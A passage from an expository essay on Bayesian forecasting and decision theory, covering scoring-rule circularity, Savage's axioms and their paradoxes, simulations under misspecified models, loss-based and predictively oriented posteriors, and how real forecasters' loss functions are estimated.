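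### Does the scoring rule assume the answer?

John Norton objects, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, that accuracy alone proves almost nothing and that the choice of scoring rule does all the work. Replace the exponent 2 in squared error with another number n. With r possible outcomes and equal forecasts for all of them, the loss is the same whatever happens, and the forecast that minimises it is

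x = 1 / [1 + (r − 1)^(1/(n−1))]

For three outcomes and n = 2 this gives 1/3, as it should. With n = 3 it gives 0.414, so three forecasts that add up to 1.24 have a loss of 0.343 whatever happens, and the coherent forecasts of 1/3 have a loss of 0.370. An exponent of 2.01 is enough to break the result, although the total is then only 1.005. (With two outcomes the best equal forecasts are 1/2 for every n above 1, so the rain example hides the problem.)

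Proper scoring rules avoid this, but Norton replies that statisticians designed them to reward reports that are probabilities. Someone who believed both an event and its negation to degree 0.6, and weighted the two possible losses by those numbers, would minimise squared error by reporting 0.5 for each. The score is harmless for eliciting beliefs already known to be probabilities, but it isn't neutral evidence that beliefs should be probabilities.

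James Joyce, who revived the accuracy argument in 1998, tried to justify the scoring rule from general conditions on measures of accuracy. One of these, a symmetry condition, allows only the exponent 2, and Norton finds no independent reason to accept it. In 2009 Joyce conceded that the conditions were "not all well justified". His replacement condition rules out any score under which some coherent forecast does worse than an incoherent one in every outcome. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew objected that this gives probabilities a privileged status from the start.

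A better reply starts from decisions. Schervish's result, described earlier, obtains squared error by adding up the penalties of users who act at different thresholds, so nobody has to choose the exponent 2. It does assume that users act on a forecast of 0.3 whenever their threshold is below 0.3, and so treat the forecast as a betting rate. Norton therefore seems right that accuracy alone does not lead to probability. But forecasters publish numbers to guide action, and the argument from sure loss still works for those numbers.

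Norton makes the more general complaint that any proof of the need for probabilities must have premises at least as strong as its conclusion. This is true of every valid proof, including Savage's. But a proof can replace a claim that is hard to judge, such as "degrees of belief should add up", with claims that are easier to judge, such as the sure-thing principle.

### Beliefs before the problem, weights after it

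In Savage's theory, a company has a single ranking of all acts before it faces any particular forecasting problem, and its probabilities come from that ranking. The same probabilities apply to every loss function and sample size, whereas the prior from a complete-class theorem can change with either.

Savage's theorem also offers less in some respects. It doesn't use risk curves, so it gives no assurance about how a rule performs if the probabilities are wrong. It doesn't cover priors with infinite total weight, because Savage's probabilities add up to one. It doesn't supply a model either, so the company's ranking yields probabilities for lists of counts, but the axioms don't require those counts to be Poisson.

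De Finetti's representation theorem of 1937 partly closes this gap. Suppose the company gives every reordering of an endless series of daily counts the same probability. Its probabilities then match those of someone who has a prior over long-run distributions of counts and treats the days as independent given the distribution. Limiting those distributions to Poisson ones is a further assumption, which the company has to defend from what it knows about repair calls.

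### Choices that break the sure-thing principle

Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to the sure-thing principle. In it, people choose between gambles A and B, then between gambles C and D, where a draw picks one of 100 tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
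| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give the arithmetic. If nothing has utility 0, $5 million has utility 1 and $1 million has utility u, then choosing A over B requires 0.11u to be more than 0.10, and choosing D over C requires it to be less. No value of u allows both. The preferences conflict because A and B have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, and with that column of the table covered the two choices are identical. Savage first picked A and D, then changed his mind after laying the options out by ticket.

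Suppose someone who wants A and D learns, before choosing, that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11. The remaining options are the same in both problems. If they take the sure million both times, they break their plan in the second problem and give up dynamic consistency. If they stick to both plans, they let prizes they can no longer win affect the choice and give up consequentialism.

Daniel Ellsberg's example bears more directly on forecasting, because it concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies that black is more likely than red.

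Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 model fits these choices by judging each act by its worst expected value over a set of priors. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the worst expected value is 0 for black and 1/3 for red. It is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, connect such models to Bayesian prediction. A forecaster who is neutral about ambiguity uses the predictive distribution. One who dislikes ambiguity reweights the posterior within limits, forms a predictive distribution from each permitted reweighting, and judges an act by the worst of them. If the repair company may at most double the weight of any part of its posterior, its expected number of calls tomorrow ranges from 1.02 to 1.98, compared with an ordinary predictive mean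 of 1.5. After 40 calls in 30 days, the range would narrow to 1.19 to 1.52. Van Oosten and Wang prove that, as the posterior concentrates, the range generally shrinks towards a single value and the decision approaches the one a forecaster who knew the true distribution would make.

A drawback of aversion to ambiguity is that the worst case can differ before and after the data are seen, as in the earlier example of the official and the policy study. Lim attributes this to beliefs that the later calculation brings in from outside the original set of priors. The calculation stays within that set only if the ambiguity is confined to how probability is spread within each group of parameter values that the data can't distinguish, and the spread in one group doesn't restrict the spread in another. The official's set failed this test because it required the possible harm and the possible benefit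 to be the same size.

People do behave as these models suggest. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment that rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants. It sorts those who departed from expected utility into people who stick to a plan, people who don't foresee changing their minds, and people who foresee it and plan around it. These findings count against Savage's theory as a description of people. They don't refute it as advice to a forecaster, but the advice is less compelling when careful people look at the table or the urn, understand the inconsistency, and keep their choices.

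### Acts nobody can rank, and states nobody listed

Axiom 1 is demanding because it requires the company to rank every pair of acts. Suppose the company can't decide between its usual prior, with a mean of 2 calls a day, and a Gamma prior with shape 6 and rate 2, with a mean of 3. After 4 calls in three days, the posterior means are 1.5 and 2. Under squared error, a forecast of 3 is worse than a forecast of 2 with either prior, so the company can reject 3. But the priors disagree about whether 1.5 or 2 is the better forecast, so the company can't rank those two.

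*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes a line of work, beginning with Truman Bewley, that drops the completeness axiom and replaces the single expected utility with a set of them. One act is then better than another only if it is better under every expected utility in the set. The company must still pick a forecast when this rule doesn't rank the options. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) use one set of priors both to rank acts and to make that choice. If an act is better under every prior, the company can convince others that choosing it is right. Otherwise it chooses the act with the best worst-case expected utility, and others can't convince it that it is wrong.

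Savage knew that the list of states causes difficulty too. In principle, a state should settle everything that matters to the chooser, but nobody can list states in that much detail. Real analyses use what Savage called a small world, like the company's four counts. If the weather also matters, one missed call on a stormy day, when it may mean a flooded house, is a different consequence from one missed call on a dry day. The small world leaves out this difference, and probabilities worked out within it may not match the ones the company would reach with the weather included.

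The axioms don't determine which prior to hold. A company certain that it gets exactly two calls a day satisfies all of them, as does one that expects fifty. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012), in *Rationality of belief*, call this notion of rationality too weak, because it doesn't separate reasonable beliefs from unreasonable ones and can't describe how anyone forms a prior. They also call it too strong, because people often lack the information to form a prior at all. The first criticism seems to rule out reading Savage's theorem as a guarantee of good forecasts. With three days of data, the prior still affects the forecast, and the company has to justify it with evidence such as records from similar crews.

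### Prior and loss come as a product

Even a complete and consistent ranking doesn't determine the prior. Suppose there are two possible states, each with probability 1/2, and an act a has losses L₁(a) and L₂(a) in them. Its expected loss is ½L₁(a) + ½L₂(a). Now change the prior to (2/3, 1/3) and the losses to ¾L₁ and (3/2)L₂:

(2/3)(3/4)L₁(a) + (1/3)(3/2)L₂(a) = ½L₁(a) + ½L₂(a)

Every act has the same expected loss as before, so every choice is the same. Data don't distinguish the two descriptions, because the likelihood multiplies both in the same way. In the two-coin problem, a forecaster with prior 1/2 on the 0.75 coin has a posterior of 3/4 after heads and forecasts 0.625. With prior 2/3, the posterior is 6/7. Multiplying the posterior probabilities by the factors in the altered losses gives 6/7 × 3/4 = 9/14 for that coin and 1/7 × 3/2 = 3/14 for the other. These weights are also in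 the ratio 3 to 1, so the forecast is still 0.625.

Herman Rubin built this into an axiom system in 1987. According to Wechsler (1991), *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, Rubin wanted a consistent non-Bayesian approach and made the axioms as weak as possible, but they still led to Bayesian behaviour. Rubin started from the options a person would accept from each set on offer, rather than from a ranking of pairs, and allowed random choice among them. These axioms give a utility function for each state. A further axiom, equivalent to the sure-thing principle, links the states, so that utility under an unknown state is "an integral of the utilities" for the separate states (Rubin, 2011, *Prior Bayes*). The weights in that integral are the products of prior probabilities and arbitrary utility scales. Wechsler compares combining utilities across states to adding up the utilities of different people,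 which have no common unit.

Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only by convention. Axiom 3 keeps the order of the consequences the same in every state, but no axiom does this for how much better one consequence is than another. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the probability is unique only if we assume that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. No choice the company makes could test this assumption, and without it infinitely many priors fit the company's preferences. The same difficulty arises for companies with incomplete rankings. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) finds that such a ranking reduces to a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function, only under a stronger axiom about tastes across states.

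The company's own forecasts are unaffected, since both descriptions lead to the same choices, and Rubin held that a coherent person need not separate the two. The difference matters to anyone who tries to infer the company's beliefs from its actions, because a manager who always rosters an extra engineer may expect many calls or may dread missing one.

It also matters for paying forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that a storm has probability 1/2, and that a dollar will be worth twice as much to them if it comes, because their own roof leaks. Under a squared-error penalty in dollars, the report r that minimises their expected loss minimises

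½ × 2(1 − r)² + ½ × r²

The answer is 2/3. The rule draws out an honest 1/2 only if a dollar means the same to the forecaster in either weather.

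## Simulated tests with matched losses and with wrong models

Savage's axioms require a forecaster's choices to be consistent, but a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Simulation checks forecasts against outcomes. A researcher specifies a process, generates thousands of data sets and outcomes from it, applies each forecasting rule to the data and averages the losses. Because the researcher chose the process, the true process is known.

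The average loss measures different things depending on how the researcher generates the data. If the researcher draws a new parameter from the prior each time, the average loss estimates Bayes risk. The Bayes rule provably has the smallest Bayes risk, so if it loses such a test in the long run, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the code. If the researcher holds the parameter fixed, the average loss estimates risk, and the Bayes rule can lose. For example, the crew's posterior-mean rule loses to the plain average when the true rate is above about 5.6 calls a day. The researcher can also generate data from a process that the forecaster's model excludes. Most of the theorems so far do not cover that case, and simulations of it have taught statisticians the most.

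### A contest under four error measures

Gneiting simulated daily prices of a very volatile asset. Each price Y is the square of a normal variable Z with mean zero and variance v, and the variance changes from day to day:

v today = 0.20 × (Z yesterday)² + 0.75 × (v yesterday) + 0.05

Given v, the mean price is v, which averages 1 over the long run. A "statistician" who knows the process and today's v forecasts v each day. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. "Mr. Bayes" knows what the statistician knows and also which error measure the judges will use, and he reports the Bayes forecast for that measure. The table gives average scores over 100,000 days. Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

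| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats both careless rivals only under squared error, the only one of the four measures for which the mean is the best forecast. Under absolute error the pessimist wins narrowly. A squared normal variable falls below its mean 68% of the time, so the statistician's forecast is usually too high, and the median price is only 0.455v. Under relative error the loss is at most 1 when a forecast is too high but has no limit when it is too low, which favours the optimist. The Bayes forecast under this measure is 2.366v, the median of the price distribution after each price is reweighted in proportion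 to its size.

Mr. Bayes and the statistician have the same information, so the gap between them comes entirely from knowing the measure. Under absolute error, the gap is about 11%, ten times the margin by which the pessimist beat the statistician.

Simulation also gives unreliable estimates of expected loss in two of the columns. The expected percentage error of any positive forecast is infinite in this process, because prices very close to zero are too common. The scores in that column would keep growing with more days, while a forecast of practically zero scores 1.00 because it is never wrong by more than the whole price. The squared errors have finite expectations, but 100,000 days are too few to estimate them well. The exact expected squared error of the statistician's forecast is about 11.1, more than twice the simulated figure, because rare and very volatile spells contribute much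 of it. The ranking under squared error is reliable because the mean is provably optimal, but the simulation estimates the gaps between the scores poorly.

The contest does not test learning from data, since the statistician and Mr. Bayes both know the true process.

### Networks that learn the predictive distribution

In another kind of simulation, a neural network learns the Bayes forecast by trial and error, without being given Bayes' formula. *Position* (2025) describes how to train such a network, called a prior-data fitted network. A researcher draws a parameter from the prior, generates a data set from it, hides one outcome and has the network predict a distribution for that outcome. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the log loss and repeats the process with a new data set, often millions of times.

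The average log loss in training is the Bayes risk, which the predictive distribution minimises. A network that is flexible enough and trains long enough should therefore learn to output that distribution. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) applies the same argument to the parameters of a model of animal diets. If the network forecasts a hidden parameter instead of a hidden outcome, the posterior minimises the expected loss.

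In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared a prior-data fitted network with a careful conventional calculation that ran 24 separate chains of simulated draws from the posterior for each data set. The conventional calculation had the lower log loss, but the gap was small. It was largest for data set sizes that had been rare in training.

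They also trained networks independently and compared their answers on real classification data. More training data cut the estimation error 30- to 50-fold. But beyond about 10,000 training data sets, the share of cases on which two networks disagreed about the most probable class fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Averaging the forecasts of several networks improved the log score by 1.7% to 3.1%. This improvement follows from the same Jensen argument that favours the predictive distribution over a random draw from the posterior.

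These results confirm the theorem about log loss in an unexpected way, and the theorem's condition also applies to the network. The network learns the predictive distribution for the prior that generated its training data. If the real problems come from a different prior, even a perfectly trained network gives the Bayes forecast for the wrong prior.

### A fair coin and two biased models

The two-coin model gives the coin a heads probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, with an even prior, so it is misspecified if the coin is fair.

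Each head multiplies the posterior odds on the 0.75 coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 55 heads in 100 tosses the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and the Bayes forecast for the next toss is 0.75 to four decimal places. The expected log loss of that forecast, for a fair coin, is

−½ log 0.75 − ½ log 0.25 = 0.837

An even mixture of the two coins forecasts 0.5 and has an expected log loss of 0.693, the lowest possible. The forecaster started with this mixture, and updating on the tosses made the forecasts worse.

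Getting 55 heads in 100 tosses is not unusual, since one side leads by at least ten in 37% of such runs with a fair coin. Averaged over all possible runs, the expected log loss of the Bayes forecast after 100 tosses is 0.815. More data increase this loss, because the typical lead grows like the square root of the number of tosses, and the odds are 3 to the power of that lead.

The guarantee for mixtures under log loss still holds, because it doesn't require any of the models to be true. Over the 100 tosses, the Bayesian forecaster's total loss is 78.9 nats, log 2 more than the better coin's 78.2. But always forecasting 0.5 would have given a loss of only 69.3.

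If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the models are no longer equally bad. The expected log loss per toss is 0.727 for the 0.75 coin and 0.947 for the 0.25 coin. The posterior odds depend on the difference between the total losses, which grows by 0.22 nats per toss on average, so the weight on the 0.25 coin shrinks exponentially. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of the 0.75 coin. The forecast then stays very close to 0.75, although weights of 0.7 on the 0.75 coin and 0.3 on the 0.25 coin would give a forecast of 0.6 and reduce the expected loss to 0.673.

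In general, under regularity conditions, the posterior also settles on the parameter value with the smallest expected log loss, whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credits this result to Robert Berk in 1966 and to later work by Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart. If the model includes the true distribution, that is the closest one. Otherwise the forecaster becomes certain of one imperfect distribution, even where an average of several would predict better.

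The damage from a wrong model depends on the loss. Suppose the repair crew's calls come in bursts, with each day's rate drawn from a Gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and rate 1. The daily counts then have mean 1.5 and variance 3, whereas a Poisson model's mean and variance are equal. The closest Poisson distribution has a rate of 1.5, so after years of data the company's forecast under squared error is 1.5, which is right. But its forecast distribution gives five or more calls a probability of 0.019 when the true figure is 0.064. A manager who wants enough engineers on at least 95% of days would roster for four calls when five are needed. The company's expected log loss also stays about 0.13 nats a day higher than under the true distribution, however much data it collects. That is ten times the penalty for plugging in a single rate after three days of data.

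The company would also be too sure of the mean. After a large number of days n, the posterior variance of the rate is about 1.5/n, but the variance of the average count is 3/n. A 95% posterior interval for the rate would therefore contain the true mean only about 83% of the time.

### Good log loss and bad squared error

Squared-error predictions were unharmed in the crew's case. The best-known example in which they are harmed comes from regression. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen simulated an outcome equal to 0.1 times the sum of four predictors, plus noise. The forecaster has 50 candidate predictors, or 100 in a second experiment, does not know how many matter, and spreads a prior over regressions of every size. All of these regressions assume that the noise has constant variance.

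In the control runs this assumption was true, with a noise variance of 1/40. In the other runs, a fair coin flip determined the type of each data point. On heads, every predictor and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the point was generated as in the control runs but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance and the best regression available to the forecaster were the same as in the control runs. The points at zero seem helpful because they lie exactly on the true regression line.

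With constant noise, standard Bayesian averaging did very well, and adding 50 useless predictors made no difference. With the easy points, the posterior moved towards regressions with far too many predictors. Averaged over 30 runs, the squared-error risk of Bayesian averaging was about three times that of the best regression until about 100 observations, and the method also underestimated this risk. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50.

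Log loss was fine throughout. For any single regression with a given noise variance, a low expected log loss means a low expected squared error, but the forecaster uses an average of regressions. Regressions with many predictors disagree where the predictors are far from zero and nearly agree at zero, so their average is a narrow distribution at the easy points and a wide one elsewhere. This spread matches the real noise better than any single regression can, which gives the average a low log loss even though its mean is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect "hypercompression".

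Their repair was to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' formula, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. For regression coefficients with a normal prior, a rate of η gives the same posterior mean as multiplying the prior variance by η, so a small rate pulls the coefficients more strongly towards the prior mean. To choose η, the SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order for each of a list of rates. At each observation, it averages the log losses of the parameter values over the posterior from the earlier observations. It keeps the rate with the smallest total. This total includes a penalty when the posterior contains regressions that disagree, whereas ordinary log loss would average their forecasts before taking the loss.

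In one example SafeBayes chose a rate η of about 0.4. Its squared error with the easy points was about the same as in the control runs with half as much data, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. Choosing η by the marginal likelihood failed badly, and so did cross-validation, which tests each rate on held-out points, when it used log loss. Cross-validation worked when it used squared error, the loss the forecaster cared about.

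Grünwald and van Ommen admitted that they chose their data "evilly" and left open how often real data behave this way. The problem was smaller but still present when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero.

In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) later simulated 1,000 data sets from a normal distribution and varied the learning rate η from 0.01 to 100. The rate affected the forecasts when samples were small, but with moderate samples the forecasts were nearly the same over a wide range of rates. They proved that this happens whenever the posterior concentrates, even if the model is wrong, because every fixed positive rate leads to the same closest model. This is consistent with the regression experiments, because the posterior had not yet concentrated in them.

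The same limit applies to the fair coin. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, a learning rate of 0.4 reduces the odds from 59,049 to 81, but the forecast is still 0.744. A rate of 0.1 gives odds of 3 and a forecast of 0.625, with an expected log loss of 0.725. The typical surplus of heads or tails keeps growing with more tosses, so any fixed rate only delays false certainty. At a rate of 0.4, reaching it takes about six times as many tosses.

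### Updating with a loss instead of a likelihood

A forecaster who cares about a loss other than log loss has reason to question using the likelihood. Log loss also heavily penalises giving a small probability to an observed value, so a single bad record can distort the posterior. If someone types the crew's third count as 30 instead of 3, the posterior mean rises from 1.5 to 8.25 calls.

Loss-based updating, also known as generalised Bayes, replaces the negative log-likelihood with any total loss L(θ) that the value θ would have incurred on the data:

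posterior ∝ prior × exp(−η L(θ))

Here θ can be the number to forecast rather than the parameter of a probability model. Suppose a missed call costs three times as much as an idle engineer, and the company wants to learn the best constant forecast without assuming Poisson counts. On the counts 1, 0 and 3, the total costs of forecasting 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 calls every day are 12, 7, 6, 5, 8 and 11. Starting from equal weights and using η = 1, the update gives a weight of 0.64 to a forecast of three calls, 0.24 to two and 0.09 to one. If the days are independent and follow the same distribution, the weight concentrates with more data on the forecast with the lowest expected cost, which is the 0.75-quantile of the true counts, including bursts.

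The usual argument for this formula starts from an optimisation. Jewson attributes it to Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker, who built on work by Zellner, the economist who studied linex loss. The forecaster chooses a distribution q over θ to minimise

(average of L under q) + (1/η) × KL(q, prior)

The first term asks for a good fit to the data, and the second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, charges q for moving away from the prior. Write Z for the prior average of exp(−ηL), and write q* for the loss-based posterior, which is the prior times exp(−ηL), divided by Z. Substituting the definition of the divergence turns the objective into

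(1/η) × [KL(q, q*) − log Z]

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q = q*, so the loss-based posterior is the optimum. If L is the negative log-likelihood and η is 1, this is the ordinary posterior. A forecaster who accepts the objective therefore has a reason to use Bayes' formula even if the model is false.

One reason to penalise distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence is that the result is then the same whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. McAlinn and Takanashi also argue that if a problem splits into two independent parts whose losses add, the best distribution for the whole should be the product of the best distributions for the parts. Within a broad family of penalties, only the Kullback-Leibler divergence has this property.

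Neither reason determines η. In the crew's example, suppose the costs above are in hundreds of dollars. Rewriting them in thousands divides every loss by ten, and the weight on three calls falls from 0.64 to 0.22. In tens of dollars it rises to 0.99995. The best forecast is the same in each case, but the apparent certainty about it depends on the currency unit. A likelihood can't be rescaled this way, because its probabilities must add up to one. Updating with a loss therefore requires some other rule for setting the scale. Jewson lists several, including matching the amount of information in the experiment and choosing η so that intervals have the right coverage in repeated samples. With several parameters, no single η will generally give the right coverage for all of them.

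McAlinn and Takanashi make the boundary with ordinary Bayes exact. For a fixed η, a loss-based posterior is an ordinary posterior if and only if the loss can be written as

ℓ(θ; y) = −(1/η) log p(y | θ) + c(y)

where p is a genuine probability model and c depends only on the data. The loss θ − y log θ qualifies at η = 1, because it differs from the Poisson negative log-likelihood only by log y!, and it gives exactly the company's original posterior. An example of theirs fails. For the spread σ of a normal distribution with mean zero, take the loss y²/(2σ²). The negative log-likelihood also contains log σ, which depends on the parameter. Without that term nothing stops σ from growing, and the loss is smallest when σ is infinite.

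They also suggest checking whether the sum (or integral) of exp(−ηℓ) over all outcomes is the same for every θ. This test is too strict as stated. The loss θ − y log θ fails it even though the update is ordinary Bayes, because a term that depends only on the data has to be included before summing.

Even a loss that meets the condition may not reflect anyone's beliefs. The crew's unequal costs meet it because they match a distribution that peaks at the forecast and falls off geometrically on both sides, with an adjustment at zero. But the company started from its costs and never believed that calls follow this distribution, so the 0.64 is not its probability that three calls is the best forecast. The 0.64 belongs to what McAlinn and Takanashi call a "decision posterior", a set of weights for choosing at random among forecasts.

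With this change of meaning, sequential updating still holds only in the sense that batches can arrive in any order, and total log loss is no longer linked to the marginal likelihood. Adding 1 to the loss on each of the three days leaves the weights unchanged but multiplies Z by e⁻³, or about 0.05, at η = 1, so ratios of Z are no longer evidence for one model over another. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by the scores of their forecasts. The link to expected utility is also weaker. Someone who ranks random choices by their expected loss would put all the weight on the value with the smallest loss. A decision posterior is spread out only because of the penalty for leaving the prior, and that preference does not come from expected-utility theory.

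### Scoring the averaged forecast

Changing the loss alters which parameter value wins, but the posterior still settles on one value. A newer proposal changes what the data have to score. For log loss with η = 1, the ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimises

Σ ∫ −log p(yᵢ | θ) q(θ) dθ + KL(q, prior)

which scores each parameter value separately and averages the scores. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, average the forecasts first and score the result:

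Σ −log [∫ p(yᵢ | θ) q(θ) dθ] + KL(q, prior)

After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the second objective gives the coin with a 0.75 chance of heads a weight of about 0.6, whereas the ordinary posterior gives it 0.99998. The resulting forecast for heads is 0.548, and its expected log loss for a fair coin is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693. For the crew with bursts, an average of Poisson distributions over a spread of rates can reproduce the true process exactly. More data would make the estimate of that spread more precise but would not reduce the spread to a single rate.

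McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with large enough samples and under regularity conditions, these posteriors predict better than ordinary or loss-based ones whenever an average of models predicts better than every individual model. If the model is right, they can do slightly worse, by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, the ordinary posterior's forecast intervals for redshift were too narrow at nominal levels above 90%. The new posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss.

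The method has no simple rule for adding one more observation, and its density has no explicit formula. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, solved much of the second problem by approximating the distribution with a fixed number m of parameter values, which standard software can sample. On crime records from 85 regions of 1830s France, 16 values were enough to predict a left-out region significantly better than the ordinary posterior did, in about the same computing time. The physicists' standard model of neutrons scattering off calcium is a known simplification, and the ordinary posterior's 68% interval covered only half of the measurements.

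The method stays close to ordinary Bayes under log loss, where its approximation is the posterior for an equally weighted mixture of m copies of the model, with the likelihood raised to a power. One could instead fit a mixture model directly, but would then have to choose priors for the number of components and their weights.

### Widening the model

For a fair coin, the ordinary remedy is easy to apply. One option is a uniform prior over every heads probability from 0 to 1. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, this gives a forecast of 56/102, or 0.549, almost the same as the predictively oriented one. Another option is to keep the two coins and give half of the prior weight to a third forecaster who always says 0.5. The table gives total log loss in nats over 100 tosses for two possible results.

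| Forecaster | 55 heads | 75 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two coins, even prior | 78.9 | 56.9 |
| Uniform prior over all heads probabilities | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| Two coins, plus a forecaster who always says 0.5 | 70.0 | 57.6 |
| Always 0.5 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

If one of the two coins is right, the wider models lose 0.7 or 1.5 nats in total. If the coin is fair, they save 8 or 9 nats. The 9-nat saving follows directly from the mixture bound.

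Savage's axioms recommend Bayes' formula applied to the forecaster's own probabilities. A company that uses a Poisson model for convenience, while suspecting that calls come in bursts, does not hold the beliefs that the Poisson posterior describes, so the axioms give it no reason to act on that posterior. To follow them, the company would put some prior weight on bursts. But, as with Savage's list of states, nobody can write down every way a model might fail. Jewson notes that even very complex models can be misspecified, and that a simple model has structure and a clear interpretation that a flexible one may lose. A company that keeps the simple model can still compare the model's total log loss with that of a few cruder rivals, such as the plain record of past counts. If one of them does steadily better, that is a sign the model needs widening.

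## Loss functions and biases in real forecasts

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the loss function, but real forecasters usually publish a number without stating theirs. To identify it, researchers have to look at how organisations score forecasts, interview the forecaster, or work backwards from past errors.

### Error measures in journals and organisations

Gneiting examined the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 articles that reported an average forecasting score, 177 used squared error, 51 used absolute error and 17 used absolute percentage error; some used several. Organisations have different habits, according to four surveys that Gneiting collected. The table shows the share of respondents who used each measure.

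| Year of survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

These figures describe how people grade forecasts, which may have little to do with what errors cost. Squared and absolute error penalise a forecast equally for being too high or too low by the same amount, although few businesses lose as much from unsold stock as from lost customers. Percentage error favours low forecasts only because of how it is calculated, so a planner who minimised it would regularly order too little. Perhaps few planners do, since Bower (2025), in *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry*, argues that other factors influence forecasters much more than the asymmetry of the measure.

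The European Central Bank asks professional forecasters for point forecasts without telling them which feature of their distribution to report. In its 2023 special survey, 46% said they report the mean, 23% the most probable value and 20% the median, according to ECB (2024). In 2008, 75% said they reported the mean. If a distribution is skewed, a forecaster who reports its most probable value will make errors that don't average to zero, even if overpredicting and underpredicting by the same amount are equally bad.

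### An estate agent's beliefs and costs

Cain and Janssen fitted linex loss to an estate agent's answers and obtained a prior from the same agent. The agent gave an expected value and a range for each feature's effect on a house's price, and Cain and Janssen turned the ranges into standard deviations. The agent expected each extra year of age to lower the price by $1,000, with a standard deviation of $300, and each extra square metre to add $500, with a standard deviation of $50. A regression on the 133 sales later gave estimates of −$960 and about $470.

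The agent found it much harder to say how uncertainty about one effect related to uncertainty about another, so Cain and Janssen asked for joint probabilities, such as the chance that two effects were both above their expected values. They admit that the answers were imprecise.

An overvalued house may not sell, an undervalued one may sell too cheaply, and either mistake can lead to a claim for compensation. When a linear loss function with unequal slopes is fitted to the agent's stated losses, each dollar of overvaluation costs $1.47 and each dollar of undervaluation costs $0.99. The forecast that minimises expected loss is then the 0.40-quantile of the predictive distribution.

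Cain and Janssen made predictions for two houses, one close to the sample average and the other newer and smaller, with no garage, fireplace or finished basement. They repeated the calculation with a flat prior for comparison.

| Forecast | Typical house, agent's prior | Typical house, flat prior | Unusual house, agent's prior | Unusual house, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean | $111,195 | $110,074 | $86,876 | $83,829 |
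| Unequal linear loss | $109,165 | $107,969 | $84,754 | $81,444 |
| Unequal quadratic loss | $109,984 | $108,818 | $85,610 | $82,406 |
| Linex loss | $110,455 | $109,279 | $86,068 | $82,808 |

For the unusual house, replacing the agent's prior with a flat one lowers the predictive mean by $3,047, which is more than any of the adjustments for asymmetric loss ($808 to $2,385). The agent's prior therefore affected the forecast more than the asymmetry of the loss did for this house, which the data described least well. Forecasting the mean instead of adjusting for the asymmetry would have raised the expected loss by about 3% under the linear loss and 2% under the quadratic loss.

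### Zellner's estimate from past errors

Few forecasters are interviewed in this way, but many leave a record of forecasts. Zellner estimates the linex parameter a from the mean error and the mean predictive variance in such a record. If the forecaster uses the linex rule with a normal model, this estimate is right on average, but it can be imprecise. With 20 independent errors and a variance of 2, its standard error is about 0.32, so an estimate of 0.5 would not clearly differ from zero.

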